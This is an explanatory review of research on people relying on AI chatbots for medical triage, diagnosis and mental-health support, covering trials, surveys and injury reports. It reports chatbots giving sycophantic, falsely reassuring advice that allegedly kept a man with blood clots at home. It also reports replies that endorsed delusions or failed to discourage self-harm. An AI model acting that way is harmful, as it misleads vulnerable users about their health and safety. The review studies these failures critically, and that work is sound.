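Three doctors wrote ten cases that a person might face at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each case described the symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, along with some irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. The three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

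The experiment ran between August and October 2024. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the chatbots the full text of each case, with no participant involved.

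| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People with their usual sources | A little under half | About 43% |

The control group was clearly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Its first figure is an estimate based on that ratio. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. They beat the 20% expected from guessing, but most of their answers were wrong, and they tended to underestimate how serious the cases were.

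Choosing the right level of care probably matters more in practice than naming the condition. Someone with a bleed around the brain who goes to hospital has made the right decision, even if they can't name what is wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The experiment found no sign that using a chatbot improved or worsened people's choice of care, though with 600 answers in each group it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

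The gap between chatbots and their users was also much smaller for choosing the level of care than for naming conditions. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the correct level 64.7% of the time, but Llama 3 did so only 48.8% of the time, which was not reliably better than the people using it. The larger gap in naming conditions is partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

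On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results support this only for online searches, and only for naming medical conditions. Most of the control group looked things up, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who rely on their own judgement.

### How the right answer got lost

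The researchers searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots mentioned. On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full text. Even when a chatbot suggested a correct condition, at most about half of the participants listed one in their final answer.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Others asked questions that invited a narrow answer, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

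CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes about half the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. The 95% figure comes from a task in which a doctor has already written down everything relevant, which is not a task anyone faces at home.

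The chatbots also misinterpreted what people told them. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In two conversations, a chatbot first answered correctly, then added wrong answers after the participant gave more details. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

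Even when a correct suggestion appeared, participants had trouble picking it out. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random, so they showed very little discrimination in the sense used earlier. One participant explained their choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident. A more careful participant held back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

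Ordinary tests of chatbots would not have predicted these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases they scored above 80% on a topic while their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, much better than people did with the same chatbots. Cases that were hard for the simulated patients were not reliably hard for people.

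### Too little reliance, or too much?

Participants in the experiment who received a correct suggestion but left it out relied on the chatbot too little. Those who never received one because they hadn't mentioned a symptom had a communication problem that no change in trust would have solved. The experiment is therefore not evidence that people trust chatbots too much.

Overreliance may also have contributed. Someone who saw one correct condition and one wrong one, and listed the wrong one, rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. But the researchers didn't collect participants' answers before the conversation, so they can't distinguish people whom the chatbot misled from people who already had the wrong idea. Experiments that control what the advice says can test whether people act on wrong medical advice.

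### Invented patients and retired models

One objection to the experiment is that nobody in it was ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told CNA Lifestyle that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A person in pain can answer a question about where it hurts, while a participant can only reread the text they were given. Patients also have a much stronger reason to get the answer right than someone earning £2.25 for taking part. On the other hand, participants had a clear description of their symptoms, while real patients have to describe their own.

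Another objection is that the study tested old models. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA Lifestyle that the company had phased out the model in the study and that ChatGPT's current models answer health questions significantly better. The spokesperson cited internal data, which outsiders can't check. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that higher scores will necessarily help users.

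Their doubt is reasonable when it comes to naming conditions. The old models already did that almost perfectly, so more medical knowledge would have made little difference. Choosing the level of care left much more room for improvement, because the models alone were right only 56% of the time. A newer model could also help by asking better questions.

### Testing ChatGPT Health without users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently someone needs care, known as triage (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They tested the chatbot alone, without patients or members of the public.

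The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 answers. Half the answers were for cases with a single correct level of care.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
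|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In the other half, doctors considered either of two neighbouring levels acceptable, and ChatGPT Health chose one of them about 96% of the time.

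The headline result, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies, rests on 64 answers about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about these. "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right," Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health underestimated 17% of emergencies.

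Neither 51.6% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because six conditions are too few. The reviewer also pointed out that changing the patient's race or sex hardly affected the answers, so 16 versions of one case provide much less evidence than 16 different cases would.

Adding a misleading statement to the prompt, such as false reassurance, did affect the advice. In the cases with two acceptable answers, the advice differed from its usual level 13.3% of the time with such a statement and 3.3% of the time without one. The chatbot's crisis notice for suicidal users also appeared inconsistently. For a patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, and in none when the prompt also included measurements.

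The overcautious advice attracted less attention, but it may affect more people, since minor complaints are far more common than emergencies. It was worst when the chatbot had only symptoms and history, as it would with most people at home, and recommended seeing a doctor to 95.3% of patients who could have stayed at home. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it sent none of the patients with minor complaints to the emergency department, so the usual result would be an unnecessary appointment.

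### How the form of the answer changes the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test gave a misleading picture of how ChatGPT performs in practice. The company also told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health, and that it was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test ruled out such questions by instructing the chatbot in each prompt to use only the information provided and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more.

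Ramaswamy and colleagues responded to similar criticism from reviewers by arguing that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better with real patients, whose messages are vaguer than the complete, clearly written cases in the study. But vague messages matter less if the chatbot can ask for missing details.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the test format affected the results. They gave the 60 original case versions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. They varied whether the case used the original wording or wording a patient might use, and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters. The last column covers the asthma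 and ketoacidosis cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores barely changed, but the share of emergencies that the models underestimated was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Much of this difference came from converting the advice into letters. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. This advice was sensible, but the scale had no letter for it, and it was often recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". Every underestimated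 emergency in the 50.0% figure received that letter. A doctor on the team read 23 of the written answers, chosen to include hard cases, and rated 20 as safe.

The models may also have given different advice when they had to choose a letter, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the scoring. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores chatbots' triage accuracy, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after these results.

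The format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the asthma case included measurements indicating that the patient was close to respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health still underestimated the urgency in 13 of 16 answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of that case to the six other models with the same prompt, and the models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers. ChatGPT Health apparently ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may explain the difference. The asthma case without measurements is more debatable. The other models usually underestimated its urgency too, and the doctor on the team doubted that it was an emergency.

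### Chatbots that ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could interview them as a doctor would. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who had real symptoms. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose.

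A chatbot's answer counted as accurate if one of its five suggestions matched a diagnosis the participant had received from a health professional. The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy did not differ reliably between questions from medical training (77.5%) and questions from the model (72.1%). The chatbot was more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors could not examine the patient or ask questions.

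This supports Bean and colleagues' view that missing information was part of the problem, and it addresses the complaint about invented patients. But it measures only the chatbot's diagnoses. Users still have to choose among five suggestions, and participants in the UK experiment did that poorly. Fewer than one in ten of the Fitbit users reported a diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's, and those who had seen a professional may have had clearer or more serious problems than the rest.

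People seem to like health chatbots that ask them for more context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people asked about their own health, and they preferred a chatbot that did this over the model it was built on. They found it more helpful and its questions more relevant, but the comparison didn't test whether they made better decisions.

Google also tested a diagnostic chatbot with patients at a clinic in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance. In up to six of the conversations, however, they put something right or supplied missing information. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study can't show whether it improved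 anyone's care. With 98 patients, it could also have missed a serious problem that occurs once in a hundred conversations.

### A trial that found a benefit

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. This difference is far larger than any effect in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

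The students had training that most patients lack. They could recognise which findings mattered and judge whether a suggestion fitted those findings, both of which the UK participants had trouble doing. But training doesn't guarantee that a language model will help. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

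The type of illness may matter as much as the training. Bean and colleagues used common conditions, which people may recognise or find easily on the NHS website. They warn that rarer conditions might give different results. The students' largest gain came on a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students using a language model, 85.3% put that diagnosis first, compared with none in the control group.

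## Do people follow medical advice from AI when it is wrong?

People who read inaccurate medical answers from a language model said they would follow them about as readily as doctors' answers. In another trial, doctors made worse diagnoses when the ChatGPT suggestions they received contained planted errors. These studies compared responses to advice already judged right or wrong, which the UK experiment in the last section did not do. But they used written questions and case descriptions. The evidence that chatbot advice has injured anyone consists of individual cases.

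### Doctors' answers and GPT-3's answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted, and registered doctors had answered, on the website HealthTap. Four doctors judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers scored 56% of the answers as accurate and 44% as inaccurate.

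The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten questions, with answers drawn at random from 30 written by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, half of them accurate and half inaccurate. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In the second, they imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing the source.

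| Average rating (1 to 5, except the first row) | Doctors | GPT-3, accurate | GPT-3, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

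Participants rated the accurate GPT-3 answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. Participants rarely recognized inaccurate answers, accepting 87% of them as valid.

The doctors' answers were a low standard for comparison. In *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, Hedrih (2025) notes that doctors usually volunteer on such forums and may aim to be useful rather than thorough. One doctor's reply about headaches repeated most of the patient's question before recommending a visit to a family doctor or neurologist. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's.

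Some of the answers labelled "inaccurate" may have been doubtful rather than dangerous, because an answer got that label even if three doctors chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". The four doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. When six other doctors rated answers from GPT-3 and the forum doctors without knowing the source, they found no reliable difference in accuracy. Participants who rated the two sources about equally therefore agreed with those experts on average, but they still failed to notice which individual answers were poor.

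People who say they would follow advice also may not do so in practice, and nobody in the study was ill or had asked the question. Some of GPT-3's advice was harmless to follow. For example, its answer about taking medical marijuana with heart drugs recommended consulting a healthcare provider. Shekar and colleagues warn that inaccurate answers could send people to a doctor unnecessarily, but the experiment didn't establish which visits would have been unnecessary.

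In the third experiment, participants read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate GPT-3 answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. The labels barely changed most other ratings.

The study used a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT, so its error rate of 44% is not evidence of how often current chatbots are wrong. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about readers still apply, because newer models also produce false statements. This is plausible, since newer models write more fluently and their errors should be at least as hard for a layperson to spot. But the study tested only one model, so it did not check whether readers respond the same way to newer ones.

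### What people report doing

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024 about what they had done with health information they found online. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it.

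| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 63.2% | 49.5% |
| Health websites | 203 | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Health forums | 84 | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 48.4% | 19.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 58.5% | 11.3% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 41.7% | 12.5% |

The rates of following advice and of checking it were both lower for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Yun and Bickmore conclude that people used chatbots more cautiously, which fits the low rate of following advice but not the low rate of checking. At least 18 of the 30 people who followed a chatbot's advice did so without checking it, since only 12 people checked. People listed 16 ways they had checked a chatbot's information, mostly web searches and health websites, and none was asking a doctor. For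 information from search engines, asking a health professional was the most common method.

Only 63 people used chatbots, so the true share who followed the advice could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. Chatbot users were also less likely than search-engine users to ask about conditions or symptoms (54% versus 85%). About a third asked about diet and a third about fitness, and someone may ignore a chatbot's exercise plan because they don't feel like exercising rather than because they distrust it.

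Chatbot users typically agreed that the information was accurate (a median of 4 out of 5), as did users of every other source. But the researchers had no independent check of its accuracy, so the survey can't show how often people relied on wrong information from chatbots. The participants regularly used a website for paid online studies, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Chatbot use for health has also grown since the survey, as KFF's polls show.

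### Doctors who received planted errors

Doctors know far more medicine than the participants in these two studies, so they might be better at catching a chatbot's mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to test this in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual sources.

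Half the doctors received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
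| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they include the three cases without errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who saw the errors. But some doctors may have noticed an error and then distrusted the correct suggestions too, in which case part of the loss came from relying on ChatGPT too little.

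Every participant had taken the 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it did not prevent the loss. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a wrong suggestion is worse than no suggestion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study in which 223 healthcare professionals did a simulated diagnostic task. Incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, according to the review, though this probably refers to the odds rather than the probability.

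Experience seems to offer some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

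| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost 37 percentage points. The suggestions were ratings on a scale, with no conversation or fluent explanation, so people can rely too much on an AI even when it has none of the features that make a chatbot persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a chatbot's confident language makes the problem worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

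A newer trial, by some of the researchers who ran the one in Pakistan, suggests that doctors do better when they are warned which AI suggestions to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on assessments by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

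### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors also miss out on correct advice. In the trial mentioned in the last section, fifty doctors diagnosed up to six written cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*; figures from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of the possible gain.

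*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient-care tasks, and notes that the benefits may be larger when doctors are also trained in AI.

Whether an AI helps doctors overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 30, compared with no advice. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctor gains 8 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30). If it is wrong in half of them, as it was for the misled group in Pakistan, the doctor loses 10. The effects cancel out when the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases. Researchers plant many errors in these trials because they would otherwise need far more cases to see how doctors respond. The trials can therefore measure the effect of a wrong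 suggestion, but not how much harm AI causes in a clinic.

Some evidence comes from clinical practice, but it involves older technology. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the error in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients unnecessarily received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, these clinicians overruled most of the errors.

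### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known report of an injury linked to a chatbot's health advice concerns a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations. Doctors diagnosed bromism, which is poisoning from long exposure to bromide. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, bromism was common in the early 20th century, when people took bromide as a sedative, and was once linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

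His doctors published the case in August 2025 in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. The case is strong evidence that bromide made him ill, but much weaker evidence about what ChatGPT told him. BOOM reports that the doctors couldn't verify his exchange with the chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery*, rightly writes only that AI "may have" influenced the psychosis.

The wording of the exchange matters because sodium bromide has uses outside food, such as cleaning. If the man asked what can replace chloride without mentioning his diet, the chatbot could have correctly named bromide for another purpose. He would then have misapplied a true statement, and the chatbot's failure would have been not asking why he wanted to know. If it told him to eat bromide, he followed dangerously wrong advice. The published case doesn't show which happened. Either way, the poison caused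 his delusions, whereas the next section covers reports of people who became delusional through long conversations with chatbots.

### The lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor mentioned earlier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* describes his account in detail, but no court has ruled on it. He says he began using GPT-4o in June 2024 to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. Later he gave it lab results and scans, and he alleges that it diagnosed a nervous system disorder, recommended supplements and proposed doses of prescription drugs.

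In June 2025, Winters had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and once had to stop mid-sermon. According to WCBI's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay at home in a recliner, and that his condition would be serious only if he had another eight to ten episodes. On the day of his emergency, he asked whether he should go to hospital for tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT allegedly reassured him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Hours later he was in hospital with blood clots in both lungs.

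In the complaint, Winters' lawyers blame several influences that earlier sections examined. IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* reports that they cite the chatbot's confident tone, religious language and "sycophantic nature" as reasons he trusted it over people who urged him to get help. If the quotations are accurate, they show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how much each feature affected his decision.

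Winters also makes two claims in the lawsuit about how the advice injured him. He says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and ChatGPT delayed his treatment by attributing them to something else. He also says his doctors thought the embolism probably developed because he had been immobile for so long, which would mean the advice helped cause it. Both claims could be true if a smaller clot came first and weeks in the recliner made his condition worse, but each needs its own medical evidence.

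OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He added that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps is misguided, and that AI can help people prepare for conversations with professionals. OpenAI's terms of use warn users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. A spokesperson pointed to the same terms when Live Science asked about the bromide case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. These terms may matter in court, but they are weak evidence of what users believe, since few people read them before asking about a symptom.

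### What individual cases can establish

A case report can show that a particular kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens. According to El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reprints part of one such report, the patient at first told doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. Before 2025, few doctors would have thought to ask a patient with sudden paranoia whether a chatbot had influenced his diet, but those who have read about this case may now ask.

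It is harder to show that the chatbot caused the harm, because that requires knowing what the person would have done without it. Someone determined to avoid chloride might have found bromide through a search engine. The chatbot's role is clearer in Winters' case, if his account is right. He says that other people were urging him to go to hospital and that the chatbot's reassurance kept him at home.

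These two well-known cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, which would require the number of people injured and the number who received similar advice. Gallup and West Health estimate that roughly 14 million Americans have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. If one in 100,000 of them were seriously harmed, that would be 140 people, and if one in 1,000 were, it would be 14,000. The two cases are compatible with either figure because nobody is counting systematically. Many injured people may never mention a chatbot to their doctor, and most doctors who do hear about one won't publish a report.

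Published cases are also unusual because of how they are selected. Journal editors want cases that teach doctors something new, lawyers take cases they think they can win, and reporters prefer dramatic ones. Few would publicize the case of a man who puts off an appointment because a chatbot reassured him, and whose cancer is found two months later than it might have been, or of a woman who goes to hospital in time because a chatbot told her to. To estimate how often chatbots injure or help people, researchers would have to follow a large group of users, record what the chatbot advised and what each person did, and compare their health with that of similar people who didn't use one.

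## What happens when people rely on chatbots for emotional and mental-health support?

In randomised trials lasting a few weeks, people who used a therapy chatbot generally ended up with fewer symptoms of depression than people who used none. But these trials often excluded people with serious mental illness. When researchers tested ordinary chatbots on messages from people who were suicidal or losing touch with reality, some replies endorsed delusions or failed to discourage self-harm.

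*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 24% of adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship. These uses are still a small part of what chatbots do. Anthropic estimates that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

The chatbots people turn to for support are built for different purposes. Therapy chatbots such as Therabot are designed to treat symptoms with established methods. General assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions about anything, including a user's marriage or low mood. Companion chatbots such as Replika play a friend or partner. Therabot's developers wrote that companion chatbots can be very engaging but are not trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows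 Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). Users may not notice the difference. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that a character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" on the companion site Character.AI had taken part in nearly 20 million chats.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025). It recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot users received daily prompts to talk to it, and they could keep using it for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

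Symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list, after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) puts the average reductions at 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. These figures are the changes among Therabot users, not the differences between them and the waiting list. People often join a trial when they feel worst, and some recover without treatment, so the chatbot probably caused only part of the 51% reduction. People on a waiting list also know they aren't being treated, which may make any treatment look better by comparison. The summary of the trial recommends comparing Therabot with another active treatment and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

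Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist in ordinary outpatient treatment. Moore, Grabb and colleagues argue that a real therapeutic relationship requires a human, with an identity and something at stake. The ratings can't test that claim, because they measure only how the relationship felt to users. That feeling may still matter if it keeps people coming back and doing the exercises.

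Staff in the Therabot trial stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. If half the participants received Therabot, staff intervened about once for every 900 messages users sent, but more than once for every four users. Moore and colleagues point out that the researchers had screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), and that clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent. The trial therefore supports using a supervised chatbot for people who are not in crisis. Therabot's developers warn that such programs can become dangerous to people in crisis if no clinician is watching.

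### Other trials

A therapy chatbot may not be much better than an ordinary one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) or no treatment for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group by a little under half a standard deviation, which means the average chatbot user improved more than about two thirds of untreated people. There was no reliable effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and well-being.

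The two chatbots did not differ reliably on any measure, but their groups had only 44 and 60 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. If a structured programme has advantages, people may lose them by not finishing it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. The result was barely statistically significant, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.59. Results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from considerable harm (−0.85) to a very large benefit (1.67), partly because the trials had little in common. One measured anxiety on an English-language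 course in China, and another gave knee patients answers from ChatGPT before surgery. An average over such different uses is weak evidence of whether a particular chatbot will help a particular depressed person.

Older therapy chatbots, many of which choose from prewritten replies, have a longer record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results for anxiety. A single conversation can also improve mood. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The study left open whether the improvement lasts.

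### Acting on personal advice

Most people who get personal advice from a chatbot say they act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

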